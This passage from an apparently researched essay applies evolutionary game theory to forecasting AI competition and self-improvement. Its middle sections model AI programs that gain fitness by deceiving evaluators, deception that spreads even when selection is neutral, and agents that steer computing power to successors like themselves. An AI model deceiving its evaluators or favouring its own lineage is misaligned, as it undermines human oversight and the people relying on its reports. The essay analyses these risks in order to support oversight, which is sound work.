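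A forecast based on attractors can also be too cautious. In one small game, a strategy always earns less than another and dies out in every population that starts with all strategies present. But the arrows connect the whole game, so its only attractor is the entire space, including the strategy that dies out. A forecaster should remove strategies that always do worse than some alternative before looking for sinks.

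### Lorenz's butterfly and Turing's machine

The long-run behaviour of some games is far more complicated than a cycle. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, with suitable payoffs, the replicator equation can imitate almost any smooth system to any desired accuracy for any finite time.

Andrade and colleagues use the example of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from 1963 with a butterfly-shaped attractor. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point grow until two trajectories no longer resemble each other. They rewrite the equations so that each distinct term becomes a strategy, and add two strategies for bookkeeping. This produces a game with only 11 strategies, whose shares trace the butterfly exactly. The players' average regret still falls to zero, so they are learning well by that measure,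 but a forecaster with slightly wrong starting shares would soon be unable to predict which strategy comes next.

In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) construct a game in which the replicator equation simulates any Turing machine, an idealised computer. The shares enter a particular region if and only if the machine stops. Because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever stop, no algorithm can determine, for every starting point in this game, whether the population will ever reach that region.

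This limit matters in principle, but it is a weak reason to give up on forecasting actual training runs. The game has up to about 10¹⁷ strategies, although a smaller game may well be enough. The exact starting shares encode the machine's input, and sampling noise in real training would probably blur them. Training also proceeds in discrete steps. For multiplicative weights, the discrete-step version of the replicator equation, Andrade and colleagues could simulate only machines with a known limit on their running time.

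### How common is chaos?

Games built to be difficult show what can happen, but not how often. One way to find out is to study games with random payoffs. A 2018 numerical study by James Sanders, Doyne Farmer and Tobias Galla, which Milionis and colleagues cite, suggests that chaos is typical when many players learn at once.

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider all possible rankings of outcomes without ties, and keep the games with at least one pure Nash equilibrium. When many players have relatively few actions each, almost all of these games are "connected", meaning that from any combination of actions that is not an equilibrium, a series of best replies by single players can reach every pure equilibrium. The fraction of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

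In a connected game, players can reach a pure equilibrium by following a very simple rule. In each round, every player either keeps its current action or, with some fixed probability, switches to its best reply to what the others just did. This process eventually reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had earlier proved that no rule this simple works in every game with a pure equilibrium, but Johnston and colleagues show that the games where this one fails are rare.

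The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of learning. In the first, players gradually adjust their probabilities in response to accumulated payoffs. In the second, they jump between pure actions with random delays, and this randomness lets them wander until they reach an equilibrium by chance. The impossibility theorem allows the same kind of exception.

The second finding is also of limited use to forecasters. Large random games have one pure equilibrium on average, but about 37% have none, and the finding doesn't apply to those. It also puts no bound on how long play takes to reach an equilibrium, and a game with twenty players and two actions each has over a million possible combinations of actions. In a connected game with several pure equilibria, play can reach any of them from any starting point that isn't itself an equilibrium. Chance therefore helps decide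 where play stops, so a forecaster may be unable to predict the outcome even when play is certain to settle.

Competition between AI developers involves few players and very many strategies. Johnston and colleagues report that in this case, a fraction of games remain unconnected as the number of strategies grows, even among games with a pure equilibrium. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" suggests that real games are not random. Neither finding can therefore replace an analysis of the measured payoff table.

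### Which long-run claims can be computed

A forecaster with a payoff table can establish some claims quickly and others only by simulation.

| Claim | How to check it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small disturbances will not dislodge this combination | See whether every player would lose by changing its strategy | Covers only the listed strategies |
| Every attractor contains at least one of these groups | Find the sink equilibria | The table must be small enough to write down |
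| This group is itself an attractor | Check whether it is a smaller game or a single cycle, or use a payoff-based test | Failing a payoff-based test may prove nothing |
| Play can settle into this cycle | Calculate the growth factors for one lap | Someone must first propose the cycle |
| Play ends in this group with a given probability | Follow the arrows at random, or simulate | Depends on the starting point and the noise |
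| This strategy will lead on a given date | Simulate from the measured shares | Chaos can make small errors grow |

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that the time needed to find all the sink equilibria grows only slightly faster than the size of the table. For two players with 20 strategies each, the table has 400 combinations and the calculation is trivial, but for ten such players it has about ten trillion. Some large games can be described briefly without writing out the table, but finding their sink equilibria from the short description is generally intractable.

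Hakim and colleagues also calculate how likely play is to end in each sink equilibrium. From any combination, they choose the next arrow at random, with probability proportional to the gain it offers. In the stag hunt described earlier, suppose one player hunts stags and the other hares. Switching would raise the stag hunter's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and the hare hunter's from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. The pair therefore ends up hunting hares with probability 2/3 and stags with probability 1/3. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, both players end up hunting hares 58% of the time. When the players start with mixed strategies, there is no such shortcut, so Hakim and colleagues simulate a noisy version of the replicator equation from many random starting points.

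Sampling error can reverse an arrow and create or destroy a sink equilibrium, so the forecaster should use the bootstrap again and report how often each sink equilibrium appears. To look for chaos, the forecaster can simulate pairs of populations whose starting shares differ by less than the measurement error. If the two populations in each pair soon diverge, the simulations may still show the range of each strategy's share and how often each strategy leads, but the forecaster cannot use them to predict which one will lead in a particular month.

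## Forecasting when AI systems design their successors

A forecast based on a payoff table starts from a list of competitors. But if AI systems design their own successors, every round adds designs that nobody has measured, and a design's descendants can matter more than its own results. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, whose derivation of the Price equation appeared earlier, modeled this situation in April 2026.

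### Fisher's theorem and the survival of the flattest

Harris starts from biology. With perfect copying and fixed fitnesses, Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness never falls. But selection without mutation only changes the shares of types that already exist, so the average can't exceed the fitness of the best type. In the earlier example of three designs, the average approaches 2, the fitness of the best design.

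Mutation supplies new types, but most mutations are harmful, so average fitness settles where the gains from selection balance the losses from mutation. The type with the highest fitness may then lose. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) describes how a population that tolerates mutations well can displace one that reproduces faster if mutations are common enough. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest because they picture fitness as height on a landscape, where most mutated offspring fall off a narrow peak but stay near the top of a broad one.

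Harris gives a formula for bell-shaped peaks. Let f be the fitness at the top, d the number of traits that mutate, and ν the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. In each generation, a population on the peak multiplies by

f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Suppose there are two traits. One peak has a height of 2 and is as wide as a typical mutation, so ν is 1. The other has a height of 1.5 and is three times as wide. The population on the higher peak multiplies by 0.76 and the one on the lower peak by 1.08, so the lower peak wins. If mutations were a tenth as large, these factors would be 1.81 and 1.45, and the higher peak would win.

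Harris cites the RNA virus experiments in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) as confirming the prediction. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports the same effect in software, using networks that copied themselves with frequent mutations. Over time, fewer mutations were lethal and more were neutral or only slightly harmful.

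### A tree of programs

An AI system that designs its successor can change a great deal in one generation, and its changes are not random. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree of programs that starts from a single program, in which no line of descent returns to an earlier design. A modeller could not list all the programs, since even the number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

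In the model, AI systems and people control different parts of the process. A program's own code determines which successors it proposes and how often. People decide how much computing power to give its successors, and that amount is the program's fitness. If yₙ is the amount of program n now running, then the amount of program m in the next generation is

yₘ(next) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ

where fₙ is the fitness of n and Qₘₙ is the probability that n proposes m as its successor. People are therefore breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but they can choose only among the offspring that the programs propose.

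### Lineage exponents

Suppose there are equal amounts of two designs. Design A has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Design B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2.

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.44 | 47% |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 49% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 51% |
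| 20 | 9.17 | 38.34 | 81% |

B's line is larger than A's from the fourth generation on, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. A forecaster who compared only the two original designs would have picked A.

Harris measures a line's long-run success by its lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, starting from 1, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It is the line's average growth factor per generation, taken as a geometric mean because growth compounds. A's exponent is 1.1, because one good generation doesn't change an average over infinitely many. B's exponent is 1.2.

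Some lines have no single exponent. If a line's fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in phases that lengthen fast enough, its average growth never settles, much as the average shares never settled in the outward spiral of rock-paper-scissors. Harris therefore uses an upper and a lower exponent, which are the highest and lowest values that the average keeps returning to. The same definitions work for traits, and they give two criteria:

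- Takeover: if every program has either trait S or trait T, and the lower exponent of S is greater than the upper exponent of T, then the share of S approaches 100%.
- Extinction: if the upper exponent of a trait is less than the lower exponent of the whole population, its share approaches zero.

If S is ahead only on the upper exponents, it will repeatedly come close to taking over, but T may recover in between. Equal exponents don't guarantee that both traits survive. For example, a line with a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t has an exponent of 1, the same as a line with a constant fitness of 1, yet it shrinks in proportion to 1/t and dies out.

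A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the program's line produces. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and each redesign is equally likely to raise or lower fitness, by 1/2 the first time, 1/4 the next, and so on. A line whose first redesign lowers fitness can never get above 1, even if every later redesign raises it. A line whose fitness always rises approaches 2, and in the long run its share approaches 100%. In such a case, a forecaster needs to spot the early design choices that limit what later versions can achieve.

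Researchers who build self-improving programs have met the same problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose developers found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. The system instead scores an agent by the combined results of all its descendants so far. This score is a practical counterpart of the lineage exponent, although a few generations of descendants can't show what happens in the long run.

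### Why fitness can fall for ever, and what locking adds

Fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model. If each program proposes only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse, people have no alternative to give computing power to. Selection then cannot stop average fitness from falling in every generation, and it can approach zero. Even a capable system might design a worse successor because, as Harris notes, a temporary drop could be a necessary step towards a better design.

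One safeguard is to give every program at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Harris proves that, in the long run, the population's average growth factor will then be at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the guaranteed average is only 0.2, because up to 90% of successors can be less fit than their parents in every generation. Average fitness can also keep rising and falling.

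A stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. Under locking, if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose again that η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. The locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 together grow by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Every other program either has a fitness of at most 1.9 or is unlocked and loses at least a tenth of its successors to this locked group. Even an unlocked program with a fitness of 2 therefore adds at most 1.8 times its own amount to the rest of the population. The takeover criterion then implies that the locked group takes over. The same argument works for 1.99 or any threshold below 2.

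The theorem covers only reachable programs, so it excludes any better program that no AI system in the tree would ever propose. It also doesn't specify how long convergence takes. If a program with a fitness of 2 starts as one millionth of a population whose other members all have a fitness of 1.9, its lineage needs about 270 generations to make up half the population. A population of small coding agents might go through that many generations, but frontier models, with a new version every few months, would take many decades.

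The theorem implies that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly all redesign stops, which is odd for a theory of self-improvement. This makes sense if fitness has a ceiling, because little is left to gain. Without a ceiling, there may always be an unlocked program so fit that its offspring outnumber everything before it, including the locked copies. Most of those offspring could be useless. If η is 10%, close to 90% of the population can have zero fitness at a given time, even as average fitness reaches new highs.

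### When deception adds to fitness

High fitness helps people only if the fittest programs also do what people want. Harris proves that under locking and bounded fitness, the expected benefit to people converges to the expected benefit from a program at maximum fitness. The proof assumes that the expected benefit is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. Without that bound, a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, so it would not be enough for almost all programs to be good.

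Harris then models fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators. The model assumes that a program's capability has no effect on how deceptive its successors are, and that its deceptiveness has no effect on how capable they are. Under locking and bounded fitness, selection drives both parts to their maximum.

Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.5. A population can approach the maximum fitness of 2 only by approaching both limits. A fully capable program that never deceives anyone has a fitness of 1.5, so the ratio of its locked copies to the best deceivers falls by a quarter each generation, to about 6% of its starting value after ten generations. The honest copies become relatively rarer despite being useful because the best deceivers are equally useful and also gain fitness from deception.

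The result depends on deception giving a net gain in fitness. If evaluators catch deceptive programs at more than the break-even rate calculated earlier, the same proof implies that honest programs win. The two parts may also not be independent. If deceiving evaluators takes effort away from the task, the fittest program might put all its effort into the task.

### Would bounded, objective criteria help?

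Harris provisionally advises limiting fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on people's judgment. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, although they could still exploit flaws in the test. Some experimental systems already work roughly like this. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions one, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

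The advice removes both a reward and a penalty for deception, so a deceptive program that scores as well as an honest one will leave just as many successors. If 2% of honest programs' successors are deceptive and 1% of deceptive programs' successors are honest, deception will spread to two-thirds of the population without any selection in its favour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises a related worry, that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. Developers would therefore need a separate way to detect deceptive programs and keep them from reproducing.

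A test with a maximum score is an easy way to limit fitness, but it soon stops being useful. According to Anthropic, models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once most programs score near the top, the test barely distinguishes between them, and people have to choose a new one. If an AI system helps them choose, it may again gain from misleading them.

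Open-ended work is also hard to assess without relying on judgment. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge how successful its coding sessions are. Allocating computing power based on such judgments would favour programs that can mislead Claude. Objective criteria are most useful where a computer can check the result directly, as when the task is to make a program run faster without changing its output. They are less useful for choosing an assistant that gives candid advice.

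### What communication and adaptation would change

Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems. Its programs can't adapt their designs to what other AI systems or people are doing, and each program has only one parent, so two lineages can't merge their code.

Communication between lines could reverse the forecast in the example of designs A and B. Suppose A's descendants learn from B's line how to keep their fitness at 1.2. Both lines then grow at the same rate, and A keeps the lead from its good first generation, so its share of the population stays at 56%. A line's prospects would then depend on which other lines it can learn from. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that combines different branches in this way. In such a system, a useful trait can outlast the line where it first appeared, so it is safer to forecast which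 traits will survive than which lines will.

Adapting to other AI systems could change either the designs that programs propose or the fitness of existing designs. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent that proposes changes has access to all earlier agents and their evaluations, so its proposals depend on the population. The locking argument would still mostly hold in this case, because locked copies would preserve any fitness already reached, although the highest reachable fitness would depend on the population's history. The argument fails if fitness itself depends on rivals. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a locked copy of rock loses fitness when paper spreads, so there may be no fixed maximum to converge to.

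If programs and people could adapt to each other, the amount of deception might never stabilise. When evaluators learn to recognise one kind of deception, it becomes less effective, and selection then favours kinds they do not yet recognise. AI systems that could observe the evaluators might find these kinds sooner. The outcome would depend on which side adapts faster, a question Harris's theorem does not cover.

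### How AI systems already contribute to later ones

The Darwin Gödel Machine (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) is one of the closest real cases to Harris's tree. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, it selects agents from an archive to modify their own code, then tests the new agents on a coding benchmark. Its score on part of SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The archive resembles a weak form of locking because an early agent can remain available as a parent when its descendants turn out worse. But the agents redesigned only the code around the underlying language models, which never changed (*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026).

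AI systems at the large companies help build new models, but people still make many of the decisions. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In an April 2026 experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another, which Harris's model does not allow. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

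The evaluation group METR studied how much this help speeds up Anthropic's work. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A forecaster using Harris's model would need to know how often a model with some trait helps to produce a successor with the same trait, which even a precise measure of speed would not show.

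A model can also succeed without helping to design a successor. Recursive used an automated research system, the Eureka Machine, to help develop nearly every part of Flint, a small coding model for laptops. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that a small team of people and agents built the model in under four months. Even if Flint becomes popular, it will have descendants in Harris's sense only if it helps design later models. A forecast may need to follow the Eureka Machine's lineage instead.

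People may also be losing some of their control over fitness. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, a short news report from November 2026, says that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. If such an agent gave more of that computing power to successors like itself, it would raise its own fitness without being any more useful to people. Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI would then apply more directly.

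## Which goals survive when rivals can respond to them

The programs in Harris's model cannot adapt to one another, so a program's goal doesn't affect how its rivals treat it. But competitors usually do adapt. For example, a firm that expects its rival to flood the market whatever the cost may cut its own production, and the rival then earns more than if it had pursued only profit. The winning competitor can therefore have a different goal from whoever entered it.

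### Delegating to a more aggressive agent

Economists call this use of an agent strategic delegation, which John Vickers described in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows that owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to pursue profit alone if the managers know one another's incentives.

Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose how many units to make, q₁ and q₂. Each unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂ more than it costs to make, so firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). Its most profitable output is (12 − q₂)/2, so it makes half a unit less for each extra unit it expects from firm 2. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16.

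Firm 1's owner now hands the decision to an agent that maximises profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit. The agent produces (15 − q₂)/2 units, as if each unit cost 3 less. Firm 2 knows about the bonus and cuts its output to 3 units, which lets firm 1 produce 6 and earn 18. But firm 2's owner can offer a bonus too, and when each owner chooses the best response to the other's bonus, both bonuses are 2.4.

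| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent has a bonus | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only firm 1's agent has one | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both agents have one | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

Both owners would be better off if neither used bonuses, but neither gains by dropping its own. A firm whose agent maximised profit alone would earn 10.24 against a rival whose agent has a bonus of 2.4. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, although their customers benefit because total output rises from 8 to 9.6.

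The effect reverses when firms with slightly different products compete on price. Suppose each firm's sales equal 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both firms maximise profit, each charges 4.67 and earns 14.2. Fershtman and Judd show that owners in this setting penalise their agents for sales instead of rewarding them, because an agent that keeps its price high leads the rival to raise its price too. Both prices then rise to 4.91 and both profits to 14.8, at the customers' expense. A forecaster therefore has to know how the firms compete before predicting whether aggressive or restrained agents will win.

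The best bonus also depends on the number of firms. In the first example, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives a best bonus of 2.4 with two or three firms, 1.1 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. A monopolist's best bonus is zero because it has no rival to influence.

The bonus works only if rivals know about it. If firm 2 could not see the bonus, it would go on making 4 units, firm 1's agent would make 5.5, and firm 1 would earn 13.75 instead of 16. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts because contracts seldom change and repeated competition reveals them. Rivals might also know an AI agent's goals, since they can often buy access to the same model and test how it behaves. This is less likely if the owner can quickly and secretly change the agent's instructions.

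Evidence from human managers gives the theory little support. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) estimated how executives' pay depended on profits and sales, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions. The effects varied considerably between firms and industries.

### Goals that rivals can see

Distorted goals can also spread without an owner choosing them. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied populations in which agents inherit goals, choose the actions that best serve those goals, and multiply according to the payoffs they actually receive.

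Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first gets (10 − y/2)x − x². Two people who maximise their own payoffs each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose a spiteful newcomer maximises its own payoff minus half the other person's. It raises its effort to 4.52, the other person cuts back to 3.87, and the newcomer gets 16.02. Payoff-maximisers therefore cannot keep spiteful newcomers out.

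But this much spite would not take over, and a milder form does better. Two spiteful newcomers get only 14.81 each when they meet, while a payoff-maximiser who meets one gets 14.98. Under the replicator equation, the spiteful type would level off at about 13% of the population.

In games where a player who chooses x against y earns x(m + ky − x), the evolutionarily stable weight on the other player's payoff is k/(2 − k). Here m is positive, and k measures how one player's choice affects the other's returns. This result is Alex Possajennikov's, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, takes it as a starting point. In the lake, k is −1/2 and the stable weight is −1/5. In the market with two firms, k is −1 and the weight is −1/3, so each firm makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5. If k is positive, each player's effort makes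 the other's more productive, and altruism evolves. With k at 1/2 and m at 12, the stable weight is 1/3, and both players earn 67.5 instead of the 64 they would earn with zero weight on each other's payoff.

The market's outcome depends on which goals are available. Agents with a bonus per unit end up earning 11.52, while spiteful agents, which put a weight on the rival's profit, end up earning 13.5. Spiteful agents do less harm because they cut their output less when a rival expands, so each has less to gain from aggression. Predicting that competition will favour aggression is therefore easier than predicting how much damage the aggression will do.

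The formula covers only one kind of game, but Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a much more general result. In almost every game with smooth payoffs and a continuous range of choices, almost any kind of distortion helps an agent at some strength, provided that opponents can see it. Selection by payoff therefore does not lead to a population of payoff-maximisers. The market shows why. If one firm's agent has a small bonus s, the firm earns

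- 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9 if its rival can see the bonus, and
- 16 − s²/4 if its rival cannot.

A bonus of 0.1 raises the payoff by 0.13 if the rival can see it and lowers it by 0.0025 if it is hidden. The loss is small because the payoff curve is flat near the best choice, and the rival's response has a much larger effect. The theorem does not identify which distortion will win, and its proof does not cover games with only a few actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

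In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied games with a finite number of actions in which agents could have any preferences. They found that when everyone can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable, because newcomers can upset an inefficient one with a trick known as the secret handshake. In a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers can defect against the residents and cooperate with each other. They earn 1 against residents, as residents do against each other, and 3 against their own kind. The same trick would work against the spiteful firms. Newcomers could make 4.5 units against residents, earning 13.5, and 3 units against each other, earning 18.

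On this account spite should not last, whereas it is stable under Possajennikov's formula. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the missing consideration is the burden of complexity. A newcomer that uses the secret handshake has to recognise its own kind and keep two policies. If that is more of a burden than a simpler strategy, the newcomer earns slightly less than the residents while it is rare, and never becomes common enough to benefit.

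Penalties for complexity can also favor fixed actions over goals. An agent that always makes 4 units won't make fewer because of what its rival wants. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if working out the best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, always playing the ordinary equilibrium action is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single game. But an agent that faces many games needs a separate fixed action for each, while one goal can serve for all of them. The researchers simulated populations of ten agents that played two games, with a penalty for each separate action an agent had to remember. When the penalty was high enough, the populations settled on a single goal, which was altruistic or spiteful if one player's choices affected the other's strongly enough. The simulations were small, but they suggest that visible goals matter more for general-purpose agents than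 for a program built to trade in one market.

### Goals that rivals cannot see

A distorted goal loses its advantage when rivals cannot observe it. Dekel and colleagues, among others, have shown that if agents meet at random and cannot observe each other's preferences, evolution leads to agents that maximise their own payoffs.

In most real cases, agents can partly see their rivals' goals. Heifetz and colleagues analyse a game like the market above, in which agents can overestimate or underestimate the returns to their own actions and see one another's bias with a limited random error. The population still does not converge to unbiased agents, so even an imperfect view of a rival's goal can be enough for distortions to persist.

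How agents get their information matters as well as how much they get. Dekel and colleagues found that seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium, even if this happens very rarely. In the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers who recognise each other in one meeting out of a hundred still earn more than the defectors around them, because they lose nothing in the other ninety-nine. But *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive the signal. A newcomer relying on such a signal would keep mistaking defectors for its own kind and earn 0 instead of 1. Occasional inspections that fully reveal an AI agent's goal could therefore change the outcome more than constant access to a vague description of it.

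Agents may also lie about their goals. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) analyses a population in which some agents can deceive others about what they want. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable in such a population. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so cooperation would be stable only if the effective cost of deception were greater than 2.

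### When similar agents meet

Even hidden goals can depart from payoff maximisation if similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) measures this tendency with an index, σ. When a new type is rare, σ is the probability that one of its members meets another member. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself. If a new model made up 1% of the agents in a marketplace, but half of its dealings were with copies of itself, σ would be about one-half.

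If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, a rare newcomer playing x in a population that plays y earns (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x) on average, where σ is the fraction of the time it meets its own kind. A population can keep newcomers out only if its own strategy y maximises this expression. Alger and Weibull show that agents whose goal is to maximise it are stable against any newcomer that behaves differently, if there is a single best response to each strategy. Such an agent puts a weight of 1 − σ on its own payoff and σ on the moral question of what it would earn if everyone did as it does. Selfishness is stable when σ is 0. If σ is positive and an agent's payoff depends on what others do, purely selfish agents usually lose.

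In the market with two firms, the stable output is 12/(3 + σ), where σ measures how strongly agents tend to meet their own kind. As σ rises from 0 to 1, output falls from 4 units to 3 and profit rises from 16 to 18. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents always defect if σ is at most 1/4, so a modest tendency to meet one's own kind may change nothing. They cooperate two-thirds of the time at σ = 1/2, and always cooperate if σ is at least 2/3.

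Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, but agents can often choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) identifies two classes of preferences that can prevail when they do, so neither pure selfishness nor pure concern for efficiency need win. Both classes combine self-interest with concern for efficiency, which sustains efficient play and protects agents from exploitation. If agents cannot see one another's preferences, only the class that combines concern for efficiency with favouritism towards the agent's own group keeps its advantage. AI agents selected in this way might cooperate well with each other but treat outsiders, including people, badly.

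### Do markets select for accurate beliefs?

In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition makes firms behave as if they maximised profit, because firms that behave otherwise go bankrupt. A version of this argument works better for beliefs than for goals, since no trader in a large market gains much by influencing a particular rival.

Suppose an event happens in 60% of rounds. Trader A knows this and puts 60% of its wealth on the event and the rest against it. Trader B thinks the chance is 50% and splits its wealth equally. Both face the same odds, so A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) when the event happens and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) when it does not. In a typical five rounds the event happens three times, and A gains about 11% on B. After about 230 rounds, A will typically be a hundred times as rich as B.

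A can have accurate beliefs and still lose to B by betting badly. If A likes risk and puts 90% on the event, its wealth relative to B's falls by more than three-quarters in a typical five rounds. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that when all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as A does with its 60% bet, eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate traders do not necessarily win.

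*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) studies traders who choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Their patience has to be equal because saving more can make up for poor predictions. If B reinvested 92% of its wealth each round and A only 90%, B would slowly overtake A even if A placed the 60% bet.

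Sandroni's result also depends on traders being able to bet on, or insure against, every relevant event. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that when markets are incomplete, meaning some of these bets are unavailable, traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive and even displace traders with accurate beliefs. For example, a trader who overestimates an asset's return may therefore save more and end up richer.

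Selecting the best predictor can also make the market less accurate. Suppose the true chance of the event is 60%, and three traders estimate it at 50%, 58% and 70%. The first and last estimates average to 60%, but the trader at 58% is closest and outlasts them both, so the market's estimate ends up at 58%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this problem in existing models of market selection. It also gives conditions under which a crowd's errors can keep cancelling out in a model where some traders partly follow the market consensus.

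None of these results shows what the surviving traders want their wealth for. A forecaster who expects markets to select AI trading systems for accuracy has grounds to predict their beliefs, and perhaps their patience, but little else about their goals.

### Must competition produce expected-utility maximisers?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a more ambitious argument, in which he tried to predict the form of an AI system's goals from competition alone. An expected-utility maximiser behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Omohundro argued that AI systems will come to behave this way because rivals can exploit anything else. For example, an agent that will pay $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back can end up with the apple it started with and $2 less.

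The philosopher Adam Bales disputes each step of this argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris condenses in *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*. Competition does not eliminate every exploitable pattern. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Making an agent immune to every possible sequence of trades is computationally intractable, and protection against trades that nobody will offer is worthless. Suppose a flaw makes an agent lose 1 unit of payoff in one round out of a hundred. Removing it benefits the agent only if the extra checking reduces its payoff by less than 0.01 a round.

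An agent can also avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. For example, an agent might always choose the safer option and compare money only when two options are equally safe. No series of trades would leave it with a guaranteed loss. But it violates continuity, a condition of expected utility theory, because it would refuse any gamble that added even a tiny risk of an accident, however much money it stood to gain. It would also give up any amount of money to reduce that risk even slightly. Bales calls this quasi-exploitability and sees no strong reason to think AI systems will avoid it.

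Bales's last objection is that expected utility predicts very little by itself. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a positive value to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else.

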